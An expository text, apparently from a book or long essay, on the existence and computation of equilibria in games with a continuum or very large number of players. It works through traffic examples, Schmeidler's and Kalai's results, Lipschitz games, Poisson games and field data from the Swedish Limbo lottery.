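Peleg's game has no equilibrium because every payoff jumps when the number of players who choose 1 goes from finite to infinite. In a large city, by contrast, a driver's travel time depends on the share of traffic that uses the same road, and a small change in that share changes the travel time only slightly. When payoffs in an infinite population depend on shares in this way, equilibria exist under mild conditions, and often nobody needs to randomise.

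### A continuum of players

The usual model, called a continuum of players, treats each point on a line segment from 0 to 1 as an agent and measures a group by its length. The agents between 0.2 and 0.5 make up 30 per cent of the population, and a single agent has length zero. An endless list of players cannot be modelled this way with ordinary probability, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity.

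Aumann proposed this model for markets in 1964. Economists often assume that traders take prices as given. This assumption is only roughly true with finitely many traders, because each purchase moves the price a little, but it holds exactly with a continuum of traders. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) compares the simplification to the way physicists treat systems of many particles.

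A similar idea appeared earlier in traffic research. In 1952 John Glen Wardrop proposed that drivers spread over a road network until all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. This state, called a Wardrop equilibrium, is a Nash equilibrium among drivers who are each too small a part of the traffic to affect it.

Suppose commuters can enter a city by two bridges. The north bridge takes 20 + 40m minutes when a share m of the commuters use it, and the south bridge always takes 40 minutes. The north bridge is quicker if fewer than half use it and slower if more than half do. At m = 1/2 both take 40 minutes, so no commuter can gain by switching.

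### Schmeidler's theorem

The general theorem also began with traffic. According to *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020), David Schmeidler's second job, on a team advising on transport in Tel Aviv, inspired the problem he solved in his 1969 doctoral thesis.

Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, proved two results about a continuum of agents who choose from a finite set of options. An equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies, if every payoff changes continuously with what the population does. An equilibrium in pure strategies exists if each payoff also depends only on the agent's own choice and the share of agents who choose each option. Payoffs may differ from agent to agent, but they must be measurable, which roughly means that the agents who prefer one option to another at given shares make up a definite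 fraction of the population.

In a continuum, an equilibrium requires only that almost every agent plays a best reply, so the exceptions must have total length zero. These exceptions hardly matter when payoffs depend on the average. Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez (2012) point out in *On the existence of pure strategy equilibria in large generalized games* that we can switch each exception to a best reply without changing the average.

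Agents also need less foresight under this theorem than under Nash's. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that every commuter needs to guess the same thing, the share of traffic on each bridge, and that traffic follows a regular pattern from day to day.

### Why nobody has to randomise

In *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, Rath (1992) gave a short proof of the pure-strategy result, and Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez extended it. Rath looks for an equilibrium among the possible averages instead of among lists of everybody's strategies. With two bridges, an average is one number m between 0 and 1. With three options, the possible averages form a triangle. Even with infinitely many agents, the possible averages always form a compact, convex, finite-dimensional set.

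For any average m, an agent's best replies are the options with the highest payoff at m, because no agent can change m alone. Giving each agent one of its best replies produces a new average. Agents may have several best replies, so there may be several possible new averages. Ω(m) is the set of all these possible averages.

In the bridge example, if m is below 1/2, everyone's best reply is the north bridge, so Ω(m) contains only 1. If m is above 1/2, Ω(m) contains only 0. At exactly 1/2 every commuter is indifferent, so any share of them could take the north bridge, and Ω(1/2) is the whole segment from 0 to 1. Dividing the crowd fills the gap between each commuter's two separate best replies, as mixed strategies do in Nash's 1950 proof.

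The same is true in general. Suppose one way of assigning best replies gives the average a and another gives b. To reach the average 0.3a + 0.7b, sort the agents into groups by what they do in both cases. With two bridges there are four groups, such as the commuters who take the north bridge in the first case and the south bridge in the second. In each group, let 30 per cent of the agents act as in the first case and the rest as in the second. Everyone still plays a best reply, and the average is 0.3a + 0.7b, so Ω(m) is convex. This works because no single agent has any weight, so a group always has a subgroup with exactly 30 per cent of its length, which a group of three drivers does not.

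With infinitely many options, agents can no longer be sorted into finitely many groups, and the proof uses a theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940. The theorem implies that if no single agent holds a positive share of any quantity in a finite list, such as income and fuel consumption, then for any fraction, some group of agents has exactly that fraction of every quantity in the list. Rath used this kind of argument for options that form a compact set in a finite-dimensional space.

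The graph of Ω is also closed. As the average approaches m, each agent eventually stops using options that are not best replies to m, though some agents take longer than others. The share of agents still using such options shrinks to zero, so the limit of the new averages belongs to Ω(m).

Kakutani's theorem gives an average m* that belongs to Ω(m*). This means we can assign each agent a best reply to m* so that the average is again m*, and this assignment is a pure equilibrium. In the bridge example, half the commuters take each bridge, and none of them randomizes.

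The commuters may also differ. Suppose some live further from the south bridge, so that the commuter at point t of the segment needs 30 + 20t minutes to use it. The commuters with t above 2m − 1/2 then prefer the north bridge. For m between 1/4 and 3/4, their share is 3/2 − 2m, which equals m at the equilibrium m = 1/2. There, all but one of the commuters strictly prefer the bridge they use.

The proof never averages over an agent's own lottery, so payoffs need not be linear in an agent's own probabilities. The pessimist whose dislike of randomising left a two-player game without an equilibrium would not prevent one in this kind of crowd, because no one has to randomise and the average is certain.

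Riascos Villegas and Torres-Martínez also allow a finite number of large players, such as a city that sets tolls. Large players need convex sets of options and quasi-concave payoffs, the conditions for a pure equilibrium in a game with finitely many players, but small players do not. For the same reason, a market with a continuum of traders can have an equilibrium even if the traders prefer either a car or a boat to half a share in each.

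### Pigou's two roads

A large crowd in equilibrium can waste time, as the three drivers did in the earlier example. The economist Arthur Pigou described the classic case in 1920. Two roads join the same two towns. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so the second takes an hour only if everybody uses it.

In equilibrium everybody takes the second road, because it is quicker as long as anyone is on the first. Each trip then takes an hour. For any other x, the average time is

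x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers would take an hour, as before, and the other half only 30 minutes. But this is not an equilibrium, because every driver on the slow road would gain by switching.

A toll can make an even split of drivers between the two roads an equilibrium. If the toll on the second road equals the value drivers place on half an hour, they are indifferent between the roads when half of them use each. Every driver then loses the equivalent of an hour, counting the toll, so the drivers gain only if they get the money back in some form.

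The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost. In Pigou's example it is 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it is at most 4/3 in road networks of any size if the travel time on each road is a fixed number plus a multiple of its traffic.

José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses later found a short proof. Let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium, so that the road takes af + b, and let g be the traffic on it under some other arrangement. In equilibrium every driver is already on a quickest route. If the drivers moved to the other arrangement while travel times stayed the same, total driving time could not fall. Therefore

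total time in equilibrium ≤ sum over all roads of (af + b)g.

Each term on the right equals (ag + b)g + a(f − g)g. The first part is the driving time on that road under the other arrangement. In the second part, f − g and g add up to f, so their product is at most f²/4, and the whole part is at most a quarter of af². That is no more than a quarter of the road's driving time in equilibrium, which is (af + b)f. Adding up the roads gives

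total time in equilibrium ≤ total time under the other arrangement + 1/4 of total time in equilibrium.

The other arrangement therefore takes at least 3/4 of the equilibrium time.

The bound depends on how sharply congestion slows traffic. If the second road takes x¹⁰ hours, it has almost no delay until nearly everyone uses it. In equilibrium every driver still takes an hour, but sending 21 per cent of them along the slow road would cut the average to about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. This ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

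Crowds of this kind at least avoid the café game's problem of too many equilibria. Martin and Sandholm cite a proof by Igal Milchtaich that if an option gets worse as more agents choose it, a large game almost always has only one equilibrium, and when it has more than one, the payoffs are the same in all of them.

### Populations without names

In 1984 the economist Andreu Mas-Colell proposed defining games and equilibria without the line segment. His definitions work like a census table, which records how many commuters have each set of preferences and how many of those take each bridge, without naming anyone.

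The game is a distribution μ of payoff functions across the population. An equilibrium is a joint distribution τ of payoff functions and choices that meets two conditions. First, the distribution of payoff functions in τ must be μ. Second, with probability 1 under τ, an agent's choice must be a best reply to the overall distribution of choices in τ, given the agent's payoff function.

Convexity is now automatic, because if two tables contain only best replies to the same overall distribution, so does any weighted average of them. The proof therefore does not need Lyapunov's theorem. Fan and Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium even when the options form a continuum, as long as the set of options is compact and payoffs are continuous. Khan, Rath and colleagues, in *Large Distributional Games with Traits*, quote Mas-Colell's description of a fixed set of named agents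 as "a sort of straightjacket".

The drawback is that a table does not show which agent takes which action. If half of the agents with certain payoffs choose heads in the table, assigning actions to individual agents requires dividing that group in half, which is sometimes impossible when the agents are points on a line segment.

### When a line segment is too coarse

Khan, Rath and colleagues give an example in *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology* in which the agents on the segment differ in age, from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest. Each agent chooses heads or tails and wants to balance the choices of younger agents, preferring tails if more of them chose heads and heads if more chose tails.

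With 100 agents, an equilibrium is easy to find. The youngest chooses heads, the next youngest chooses tails, and the rest keep alternating by age. Every agent either faces a tie, and is indifferent, or chooses the side that is behind. The same pattern works for any finite number of agents.

On the segment there is no pure equilibrium. Suppose there were one, and that at some age heads was ahead among the younger agents. Heads must have been ahead at every age since the two sides were last level, so almost every agent since then chose tails, and heads could not have taken the lead. The same argument applies to tails, so the sides must be level at every age. The agents who choose heads therefore make up exactly half of every interval.

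No group with a definite length can fill exactly half of every interval. Such a group would have length 1/2 and would have to match some finite collection of intervals to within, say, 1 per cent of the population. It would then fill nearly all of those intervals instead of half.

Everyone tossing a fair coin is a mixed equilibrium, in line with Schmeidler's first result. The second result doesn't apply, even with only two options, because payoffs depend on which ages choose which option, not just on the average choice.

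A continuum of options can cause the same problem, because it can then be possible to tell who made a choice. In an example from *Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017), agent i chooses a number a from −1 to 1 and gets −(a + i)²(a − i)². The agent's best options are i and −i, whatever the others do. If a finite population alternates between positive and negative numbers, its choices spread evenly from −1 to 1. When the agents fill the segment, an even spread would require exactly half the agents in every interval to choose positive numbers, which is impossible.

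If we squeeze the population into the first half of the segment and put an identical copy in the second half, the share of agents with each kind of payoff stays the same. But the first half can now choose positive numbers and the second half negative ones, so an even spread becomes an equilibrium outcome. The set of equilibria therefore depends on how the agents' names are arranged, which should not matter.

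This game has pure equilibria on the original segment, such as every agent i choosing i. If payoffs also push agents away from every outcome except an even spread, no pure equilibrium remains. Khan, Rath and Sun (1994), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, used counterexamples to show that the limits on the number of options cannot be relaxed, which had been an open question since Schmeidler's article. When no single agent has weight, a pure equilibrium exists if the options are finite or countable, meaning that they could be listed, but may not exist if the options are uncountable.

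These counterexamples do not contradict Rath's result for infinitely many options. Rath's agents care only about the average choice, which finitely many numbers can describe. Agents in the counterexamples care about the whole distribution of choices, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe, and Lyapunov's theorem covers only finitely many quantities. For the same reason, the segment argument also fails when the options have infinitely many dimensions, according to *Pure-strategy Nash equilibria in nonatomic games with infinite-dimensional action spaces*.

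### Richer sets of agents

The age game has a pure equilibrium for every finite population, so the failure comes from using a segment as the set of agents, not from the number of agents. Replacing the segment with a richer set restores the equilibrium in this game.

One repair is to replace the segment with a square, so that each agent has an age and a second number that affects nobody's payoff. At every age, the agents whose second number is below 1/2 choose heads and the others choose tails. But the square contains infinitely many identical agents of each age, and He and colleagues point out that this may not suit a model in which characteristics are meant to be particular to each agent.

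Another repair uses a construction by the mathematician Peter Loeb. It starts from a population whose size is an infinitely large whole number, an idea that nonstandard analysis makes precise. The agents can alternate between heads and tails as in any finite population.

Loeb's populations are saturated, which means that no part of them with positive weight has a countable list of groups whose finite combinations approximate every group in that part that has a weight. The segment is not saturated, because the intervals with fractions as endpoints form such a list. H. Jerome Keisler and Yeneng Sun proved in 2009 that, for any uncountable compact set of options, every game has a pure equilibrium if the set of agents is saturated, and some game has none if it is not.

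The age game has an equilibrium on the square even though the square is not saturated. Wei He and colleagues explain this with a condition called "nowhere equivalence", which requires every group of agents with positive weight to contain a subgroup that the agents' characteristics alone cannot pick out. The condition fails on the segment because age picks out every subgroup. It holds on the square because age cannot separate the agents with a low second number from the others.

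They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for each of three things, provided that payoffs depend continuously on the joint distribution of choices and traits such as age:

- Every game with those characteristics has a pure equilibrium.
- Two games with the same distribution of characteristics have the same equilibrium outcomes.
- If the equilibria of larger and larger finite games approach a limit as the games approach the infinite one, that limit is an equilibrium outcome of the infinite game.

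Researchers are still studying regularity properties of this kind. A proof in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation* (2025) combines Mas-Colell's approach with named agents. It uses a fixed-point theorem to find an equilibrium distribution, then assigns the agents choices that produce that distribution.

Shapley raised a different objection to the segment in the early 1970s. Most of its subsets have no definite length, so if the agents who chose heads formed one of these subsets, nobody's payoff would be defined. Excluding such subsets forces agents who are close together to behave mostly alike, which fits badly with independent decisions.

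Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues responded by giving every subset of the population a weight. Such weights can only be finitely additive, meaning that they add up over finitely many separate groups but not always over infinitely many. The population can then be an endless list of equally unimportant agents, each with weight zero but with a total weight of 1, although equilibria may not exist.

In one example, agents numbered 1, 2, 3, … each choose between two options. If x is the share who choose the first option, agent t gets 1/t − x from the first and x − 1/t from the second. If x is positive, all but finitely many agents prefer the second option. Any finite group has a share of zero, so x would have to be 0. But if x is 0, everyone prefers the first option, so x would have to be 1. The example therefore has no exact equilibrium, but the model is good enough for approximate equilibria. If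 the first 200 agents choose the first option and everyone else chooses the second, x is 0 and nobody can gain as much as 0.01 by switching.

### Agents who misjudge the crowd

Commuters may be wrong about the traffic without ever finding out. Suppose everyone uses the south bridge, which always takes 40 minutes, because they believe that 60 per cent of commuters use the north bridge and that crossing it takes 44. If people observe only their own travel time, nothing contradicts this belief, although the north bridge is empty and would take 20 minutes. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which every agent plays a best reply to a belief that fits what the agent can see. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because any commuter would save time by switching to the north bridge.

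Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extended this idea and two related ones to games with infinitely many agents. In a peer-confirming equilibrium, agents see only what a group of peers does. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, agents consider only a fixed set of possibilities, which may not include the truth, and settle on the one that best fits what they observe.

For example, suppose commuters see the traffic figures but are convinced that the share on the north bridge is either 10 or 70 per cent. Those who believe 10 per cent expect a trip of 24 minutes and take the north bridge, and those who believe 70 per cent expect 48 minutes and take the south bridge. By the usual statistical measure, the two beliefs fit equally well when the true share is about 36 per cent. There is therefore an equilibrium in which 36 per cent of commuters hold the first belief and the rest hold the second. The north bridge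 then takes about 34 minutes, so the commuters on the south bridge, nearly two thirds of the total, lose 6 minutes on every trip. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that such agents are unaware that all the possibilities they consider could be wrong.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that approximate equilibria of all three kinds exist for any tolerance, if the agents' feedback varies continuously with what the population does. In these equilibria, the agents play exact best replies to their beliefs, but those beliefs may differ slightly from the evidence, as they would after a long but finite period of learning.

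### Computing an equilibrium for infinitely many agents

A computer cannot store a separate strategy for each point of a segment. Martin and Sandholm instead trained a neural network that takes an agent's position as input and outputs that agent's strategy. In each training step, the method picks agents at random and estimates how a small change in each one's strategy would affect that agent's payoff, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed.

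All the agents share one network. In a two-player zero-sum game, if its settings were adjusted for both players at once, the two adjustments would cancel out. Martin and Sandholm therefore use two copies of the network, one for the chosen agent and one for the rest of the population, and calculate the adjustment from the first copy only.

They tested the method on several games. In one, firms with different costs choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. No single firm can affect the price, so in equilibrium each produces as much as it can if its cost is below the price, and nothing if its cost is above it. In another, each agent chooses a number from −1 to 1 and wants to follow both its own inclination and its neighbours. The trained network's output switched sharply between −1 and 1 several times along the segment. In a third, agents look for places that are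 valuable but not crowded.

The average amount an agent could gain by changing its strategy fell towards zero during training. Each experiment took between 9 and 14 minutes to train on a single graphics processor. The network can also take random noise as an input, so it can represent mixed strategies, which the age game on the segment would require. Martin and Sandholm have not proved that the method converges in general.

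## How well does the infinite-crowd result describe a large finite population?

Schmeidler's theorem gives a continuum of agents an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A large finite population may have no such equilibrium, even approximately. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* (Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers, 2020) gives the example of a party that each person can attend or skip. Some people want the number of guests to be even and others want it to be odd. Suppose each gets 1 if the number suits them and 0 otherwise. The number always fails to suit someone, and that person can gain 1 by changing their own decision, because one guest more or less switches the number between even and odd. Whether there are two people or a million, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, nor any pure ε-equilibrium for ε below 1.

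The party is an anonymous game, since people care only how many others go. But unlike in traffic, one person's influence on the rest does not shrink as the population grows.

### Choices that nobody regrets

Suppose 10,000 commuters use the two bridges. The north bridge takes 20 + 40m minutes when a share m of them use it, and the south bridge always takes 40. In one equilibrium, each commuter takes the north bridge with probability just under 1/2. On about 95 per cent of days, between 4,900 and 5,100 commuters take it. On those days the north bridge takes between 39.6 and 40.4 minutes, so a commuter who learned everyone's choice could save at most 24 seconds by switching. With ten commuters, somebody could save at least four minutes by switching on more than half of days.

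The economist Ehud Kalai calls this effect self-purification, because the random choices themselves produce a pure ε-equilibrium. *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* (Kalai, 2001) considers families of games with finitely many options in which payoffs depend continuously on the shares of players who choose each option. For any ε, the chance that the choices drawn from an equilibrium are not an ε-equilibrium is at most ABⁿ, where n is the number of players, B is below 1, and A and B are the same for every equilibrium of every game in the family. This chance therefore approaches zero as the number of players grows. According to *Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011), Salim Rashid was the first to prove, in 1983, that large finite anonymous games have pure approximate equilibria.

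The continuity assumption rules out games with a single influential player. In Kalai's example, an expert buys the computer he prefers out of two, and everyone else wants the same one as the expert. It is an equilibrium for all the others to choose by tossing a coin. Once they see what the expert bought, about half of them will regret their choice, however many there are.

The players' private information must also be independent. In an example from Gradwohl and Kalai's *Large Games* (2021), each person gets 1/2 for staying at home. A person who goes out gets 1 minus the share of the others who are out. A television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Two thirds of the people know which it is and go out only if it is bad. The rest don't know, and in equilibrium each goes out with probability 1/2. About 5/6 of the population will then be out if the programme is bad, and about 1/6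 if it is good. If it is bad, the uninformed people who went out get about 1/6, when they would have got 1/2 at home. This loss does not disappear in a larger population, because the programme affects the choices of two thirds of the people at once.

If the conditions hold, the order of moves hardly matters either. In an example from a 2002 draft of Kalai's *Large Robust Games*, each player is equally likely to prefer either of two computers. A player gets 0.1 for choosing their favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the others who choose the same computer. If all players choose at the same time, it is an equilibrium for each to choose their favourite. If there are only two players and they choose in turn, the second would rather copy the first. But with 1,000 others, a player regrets choosing their favourite only if fewer than four ninths of the others chose it too, and the chance that at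 least one player has this regret is about one in 2,000. In the published paper, Kalai (2004) proved that equilibria of such games remain approximate equilibria if players move in turn, see some of the earlier choices, talk beforehand or revise their decisions.

Gradwohl and Omer Reingold similarly found that when individual influence is small enough, every equilibrium remains approximately stable even if a fixed small fraction of the population behaves arbitrarily. If 100 of the 10,000 commuters chose their bridge arbitrarily, for example, they could change the time on the north bridge by at most 24 seconds.

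### How small must each agent's influence be?

Azrieli and Shmaya dropped the assumption of anonymity and kept only the limit on influence. The Lipschitz constant of a game is the most that one agent's change of strategy can alter another agent's payoff. They proved that a game with n players and at most m options each has a pure ε-equilibrium if its Lipschitz constant is at most

ε/√(8n log(2mn)),

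where log is the natural logarithm.

A much simpler argument works if the constant is at most ε/(2n). From any starting list of choices, every player switches at once to a best reply to that list. The others' switches together change the payoff of any option by less than ε/2, so each player's new choice is still within ε of the best. The table compares the limits for 10,000 players with two options each and ε = 0.1.

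| Condition | Largest influence of one player | Influence of all the others added up |
|---|---|---|
| Simple argument | 0.000005 | 0.05 |
| Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem | 0.00011 | about 1.1 |
| Their theorem for anonymous games | 0.025 | about 250 |

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the simple argument covers only games in which all the other players together can barely change a player's payoff. The general theorem covers games in which they can move it across the whole range.

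The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium, which Nash's theorem provides, and draws a choice for every player. For each player and each of that player's options, it compares the option's payoff against the drawn choices with its expected payoff. Many small independent influences tend to cancel out. If n players each have an influence of at most δ, the chance that the payoff differs from its average by r or more is at most

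2 exp(−r²/(2nδ²)).

With r = ε/2 and δ at the theorem's limit, this would be 1/(mn) if a player had n opponents, and it is slightly less because a player has only n − 1. There are at most mn pairs of a player and an option, so the chance that any pair's payoff is more than ε/2 from its average is below 1. Some draw therefore keeps every payoff within ε/2 of its average. Each player's choice in that draw was a best reply on average. It may pay up to ε/2 less than its average, and another option may pay up to ε/2 more than its own average, so nobody can gain more than ε by switching.

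When the influence is at the limit, the argument guarantees only that a suitable draw exists. If the influence is half that large, the chance that a draw fails in the 10,000-player example is below one in a trillion.

The theorem also implies Nash's theorem. Each player of a finite game can be replaced by a crowd whose members each play against the average behaviour of the other crowds. When the crowds are large enough, each member has so little influence that the new game has a pure ε-equilibrium. The fractions of each crowd choosing each option then form a mixed ε-equilibrium of the original game. As ε shrinks to 0, a subsequence of these mixed strategies converges to an exact equilibrium. Nash used the same kind of crowd in his "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium.

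### A wall of lights

Azrieli and Shmaya also showed that the limit could not be much higher. Their example has two equal groups of players. Each player plays matching pennies against every member of the other group, using the same side of the coin against all of them. Which player wants the coins to match varies from pair to pair.

We can picture the game as a square wall of lights with a switch for each row and column. Each switch reverses all the lights in its line. Row players want as many lights as possible on in their rows, and column players want as many as possible off in their columns. One player's influence is at most 60/√n.

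For some starting patterns, whatever the row players do, more than a third of the columns have far more lights on than off, or the reverse. The payoffs are scaled so that a column player gets at least 1 for having such an imbalance in their favour. Now suppose every column player is within 1/3 of a best reply. Pulling a switch reverses the sign of a player's payoff, so none of them can be getting less than −1/6. With k columns, their payoffs then add up to more than

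k/3 − (2k/3)/6 = 2k/9.

Before a cap limits payoffs to between −1 and 1, the two groups' payoffs cancel out. Some row player must therefore be getting less than −1/6 and could gain more than 1/3 by pulling their switch. So the game has no pure 1/3-equilibrium.

As the population grows, the influence in this game shrinks like 1/√n and the theorem's limit shrinks slightly faster, like 1/√(n log n). But the constants are very different. With 10,000 players, the wall of lights needs an influence of nearly 0.6, while for ε = 1/3 the theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium only when the influence is at most about 0.0004. The theorem does not settle what happens between these values.

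The number of options matters too. If each player chooses a side of a separate coin for every opponent, the number of options grows exponentially with the population. Azrieli and Shmaya showed that such a game can lack a pure 1/8-equilibrium even when each player's influence is only 1/n. So for games with that many options, the simple argument's bound is the best possible, apart from a constant factor.

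The theorem applies to networks, where people respond only to their neighbours, but each person must have many neighbours. Suppose a player's payoff is the share of their neighbours who make a certain choice. With two options and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 9,200 neighbours each in a population of 10,000, and about 110,000 in a population of a million.

### Why anonymity helps

For anonymous games, Azrieli and Shmaya's limit is ε/(2m), which does not depend on the number of players. The proof assigns choices directly instead of drawing them at random. With two options, suppose each player's payoffs depend on the average number of others who choose the first option. This modified game has an equilibrium, in which the average number choosing the first option might be 5,000.4. Some players mix, and both options are equally good for them, so we can assign the first option to some of them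 and the second to the rest, making exactly 5,000 players choose the first. Everyone still uses an option that was a best reply, and the number has changed by less than one.

With m options, the Shapley–Folkman theorem lets us do the same for all but m − 1 players. Giving the remaining players definite choices too changes any option's payoff by at most m times the Lipschitz constant. A player compares two options, so they can gain at most 2m times the constant by switching.

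Random draws can fail where this method works. In another of Azrieli and Shmaya's examples, the people of a town choose between a restaurant and dinner at home. The restaurant is worth 1 if close to half the town is there, and its value drops to 0 if there are too few or too many diners. The good range is just wide enough that if everyone tosses a coin, the number of diners falls inside it about half the time. Dinner at home is worth the restaurant's average value, about 1/2, so everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium. But on a typical evening, the restaurant is worth either 1 or 0, and many people regret their choice. The game still has a pure equilibrium, in which everybody stays at home.

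In the party game, one guest's influence is 1, so even the anonymous limit gives no guarantee. Peretz and colleagues showed that small mistakes restore an approximate equilibrium. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 5 per cent chance of tossing a coin instead of following their plan. Several people will almost certainly toss one, so the number of guests is as likely to be even as odd, and no one gains by changing plans. In any anonymous game of this size with two options and payoffs between 0 and 1, mistakes at this rate guarantee an ε-equilibrium in which everybody has a definite plan, with ε of about 0.15.

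### Finding a pure equilibrium

The existence proof for Lipschitz games draws strategies from a mixed equilibrium but gives no quick way to find that equilibrium. Goldberg and Katzman (2022) proved in *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* that, for some fixed ε, finding a pure ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if individual influence shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/4). This holds for games in which a player's payoff is the sum of contributions from each of the others.

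The proof that the problem is hard starts with a game whose mixed equilibria are hard to find and replaces each player with a crowd. Pure choices in the crowds correspond to mixed strategies in the original game, so a fast method for solving the new game would also solve the original.

They also gave a fast way to turn an approximate mixed equilibrium of such a game into a pure one without random draws. For the players who were close to indifferent, the method tracks the sum of the squared differences between their two options' payoffs. It fixes all players' choices one at a time, picking each so that this sum grows little. At the end, only a few players would gain much by switching, and they all switch at once. Because they are few and each has little influence, the switches barely affect anyone else.

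Pure ε-equilibria are easier to find in anonymous games. Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou developed a fast method for computing them when ε is at least a fixed multiple of the payoffs' Lipschitz constant.

### From finite equilibria to infinite ones

If we solve the infinite game because the finite one is too hard, we also need equilibria of large finite games to come close to equilibria of the infinite one. This can fail, as in the game in which agents balance the choices of younger agents. Machado, Mazanti and Pfeiffer (2025), in *From Nash to Cournot–Nash Equilibria via Γ-Convergence*, proved that the equilibria do come close for a broad class of games in which players affect one another in pairs.

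Suppose N people each choose a holiday resort. Each person's cost depends on the resort's distance from their home, its price and the average inconvenience the other visitors cause them. Their homes are a random sample from a fixed distribution. If any two people inconvenience each other equally, this is a potential game, like the drivers' choice of roads. The game with an infinite crowd then has a potential too.

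Machado and colleagues proved that the potentials of the finite games Γ-converge (gamma-converge) to the potential of the infinite game, which means that the lowest points of the finite games' potentials approach lowest points of the infinite game's potential. When players know one another's types, such as where everyone lives, this convergence happens with probability 1.

The lowest point of a potential is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Machado and colleagues proved that the equilibria of the infinite game are exactly the critical points of its potential, where small shifts in the population's choices do not lower the potential to first order. If the cost of each pairing is continuous and bounded, this property still holds in the limit as the number of players grows, so any limit of equilibria of the finite games is an equilibrium of the infinite game. Earlier work reached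 similar conclusions for costs that vary smoothly with everything, and the new proof allows some costs to jump.

The method is less complete in the other direction. Given an equilibrium of the infinite game, it yields candidates for ε-equilibria of the finite games.

### When nobody knows how many are playing

In a lottery or an election, people don't know how many others will take part. In 1998 the economist Roger Myerson introduced Poisson games, in which the number of players is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. *Learning by Imitation in Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2015) describes two properties that make these games easy to analyse.

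First, the numbers of players who choose different options in a Poisson game are independent. If the mean is 100 players, learning that 60 chose the first of two options gives no information about how many chose the second. In a game with exactly 100 players, it would mean that 40 chose the second.

Second, a player in a Poisson game expects the same number of other players as an outsider expects in total. In most games of uncertain size, taking part is evidence that the game is large. If a game is equally likely to have 10 or 90 players from the same pool, someone picked to play should think that 90 is nine times as likely as 10. In a Poisson game, this evidence raises the expected total by exactly one, which accounts for the player themselves.

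Because there is no fixed list of players, a strategy cannot depend on a player's name. An equilibrium is therefore a single set of shares, one for each option, such that every option in use is a best reply to those shares. If there are finitely many options and payoffs are bounded, expected payoffs change continuously with the shares, so the argument in Nash's 1950 proof shows that an equilibrium exists.

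### The Swedish lottery

On 29 January 2007 the Swedish state gambling company Svenska Spel launched Limbo, a daily lottery. Players picked whole numbers from 1 to 99,999, and the lowest number that only one person had picked won at least 100,000 kronor. Numbers close to the winning one won small prizes. Each bet cost 10 kronor, and a player could make up to six. Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, compared the first seven weeks of bets, an average of 53,783 a day, with the equilibrium of a Poisson game.

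If everyone else uses the shares p₁, p₂, …, a player who picks k wins with probability

e^(−npₖ) × (1 − np₁e^(−np₁)) × … × (1 − npₖ₋₁e^(−npₖ₋₁)).

The chance of winning with k is the chance that nobody else picks k, multiplied by the chance, for each lower number, that it does not have exactly one taker. In equilibrium every number must offer the same chance of winning. There is nearly always one winner, so with 53,783 bets this chance is about 1 in 53,783. Someone who picks 1 wins only if nobody else does, which has probability e^(−np₁), so about 11 people should pick 1. Higher numbers should be slightly less popular, and hardly anyone should pick a number above about 5,500. This equilibrium is unique, but players could hardly have calculated it.

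| Week | Average number picked | Median number picked | Average winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,512 | 1,203 | 1,159 |
| 2 | 2,963 | 1,552 | 1,906 |
| 3 | 2,479 | 1,669 | 2,212 |
| 4 | 2,294 | 1,604 | 1,818 |
| 5 | 2,396 | 1,699 | 2,720 |
| 6 | 2,718 | 2,057 | 2,867 |
| 7 | 2,484 | 1,936 | 1,982 |
| Equilibrium | 2,595 | 2,542 | 2,595 |

In the first week, too many people picked low numbers and some picked very high ones. The actual and equilibrium distributions overlapped by about 50 per cent, rising to about 80 per cent by the last week. Even players who followed the equilibrium exactly would reach only about 87 per cent, because their random choices would not match the equilibrium probabilities exactly. Östling and colleagues could still reject the hypothesis that the last week's bets came from the equilibrium, and the median bet was still too low.

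The daily results were also stable in Kalai's sense, although the lottery does not meet his conditions, because one more bet on the winning number takes the prize away from its holder. A loser could have won by changing one bet only if some number below the winning one had no bets. This happened on at most 6 of the 49 days, and in equilibrium it should happen on about one day in eleven.

Mohlin and colleagues explain the improvement by imitation. People tended to bet near recent winning numbers, which were easy to find on television and at betting shops. Copying winners leads towards equilibrium in this game because, among distributions of bets that include every number, only the equilibrium has each number picked in proportion to how often it wins. Learning from one's own wins would have been far too slow, since most players never won.

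The model leaves out the lottery's smaller prizes and the option of placing several bets, and the number of bets varied much more than a Poisson distribution allows. Östling and colleagues therefore ran a small laboratory version that matched the theory more closely, and behaviour there also moved quickly towards equilibrium.

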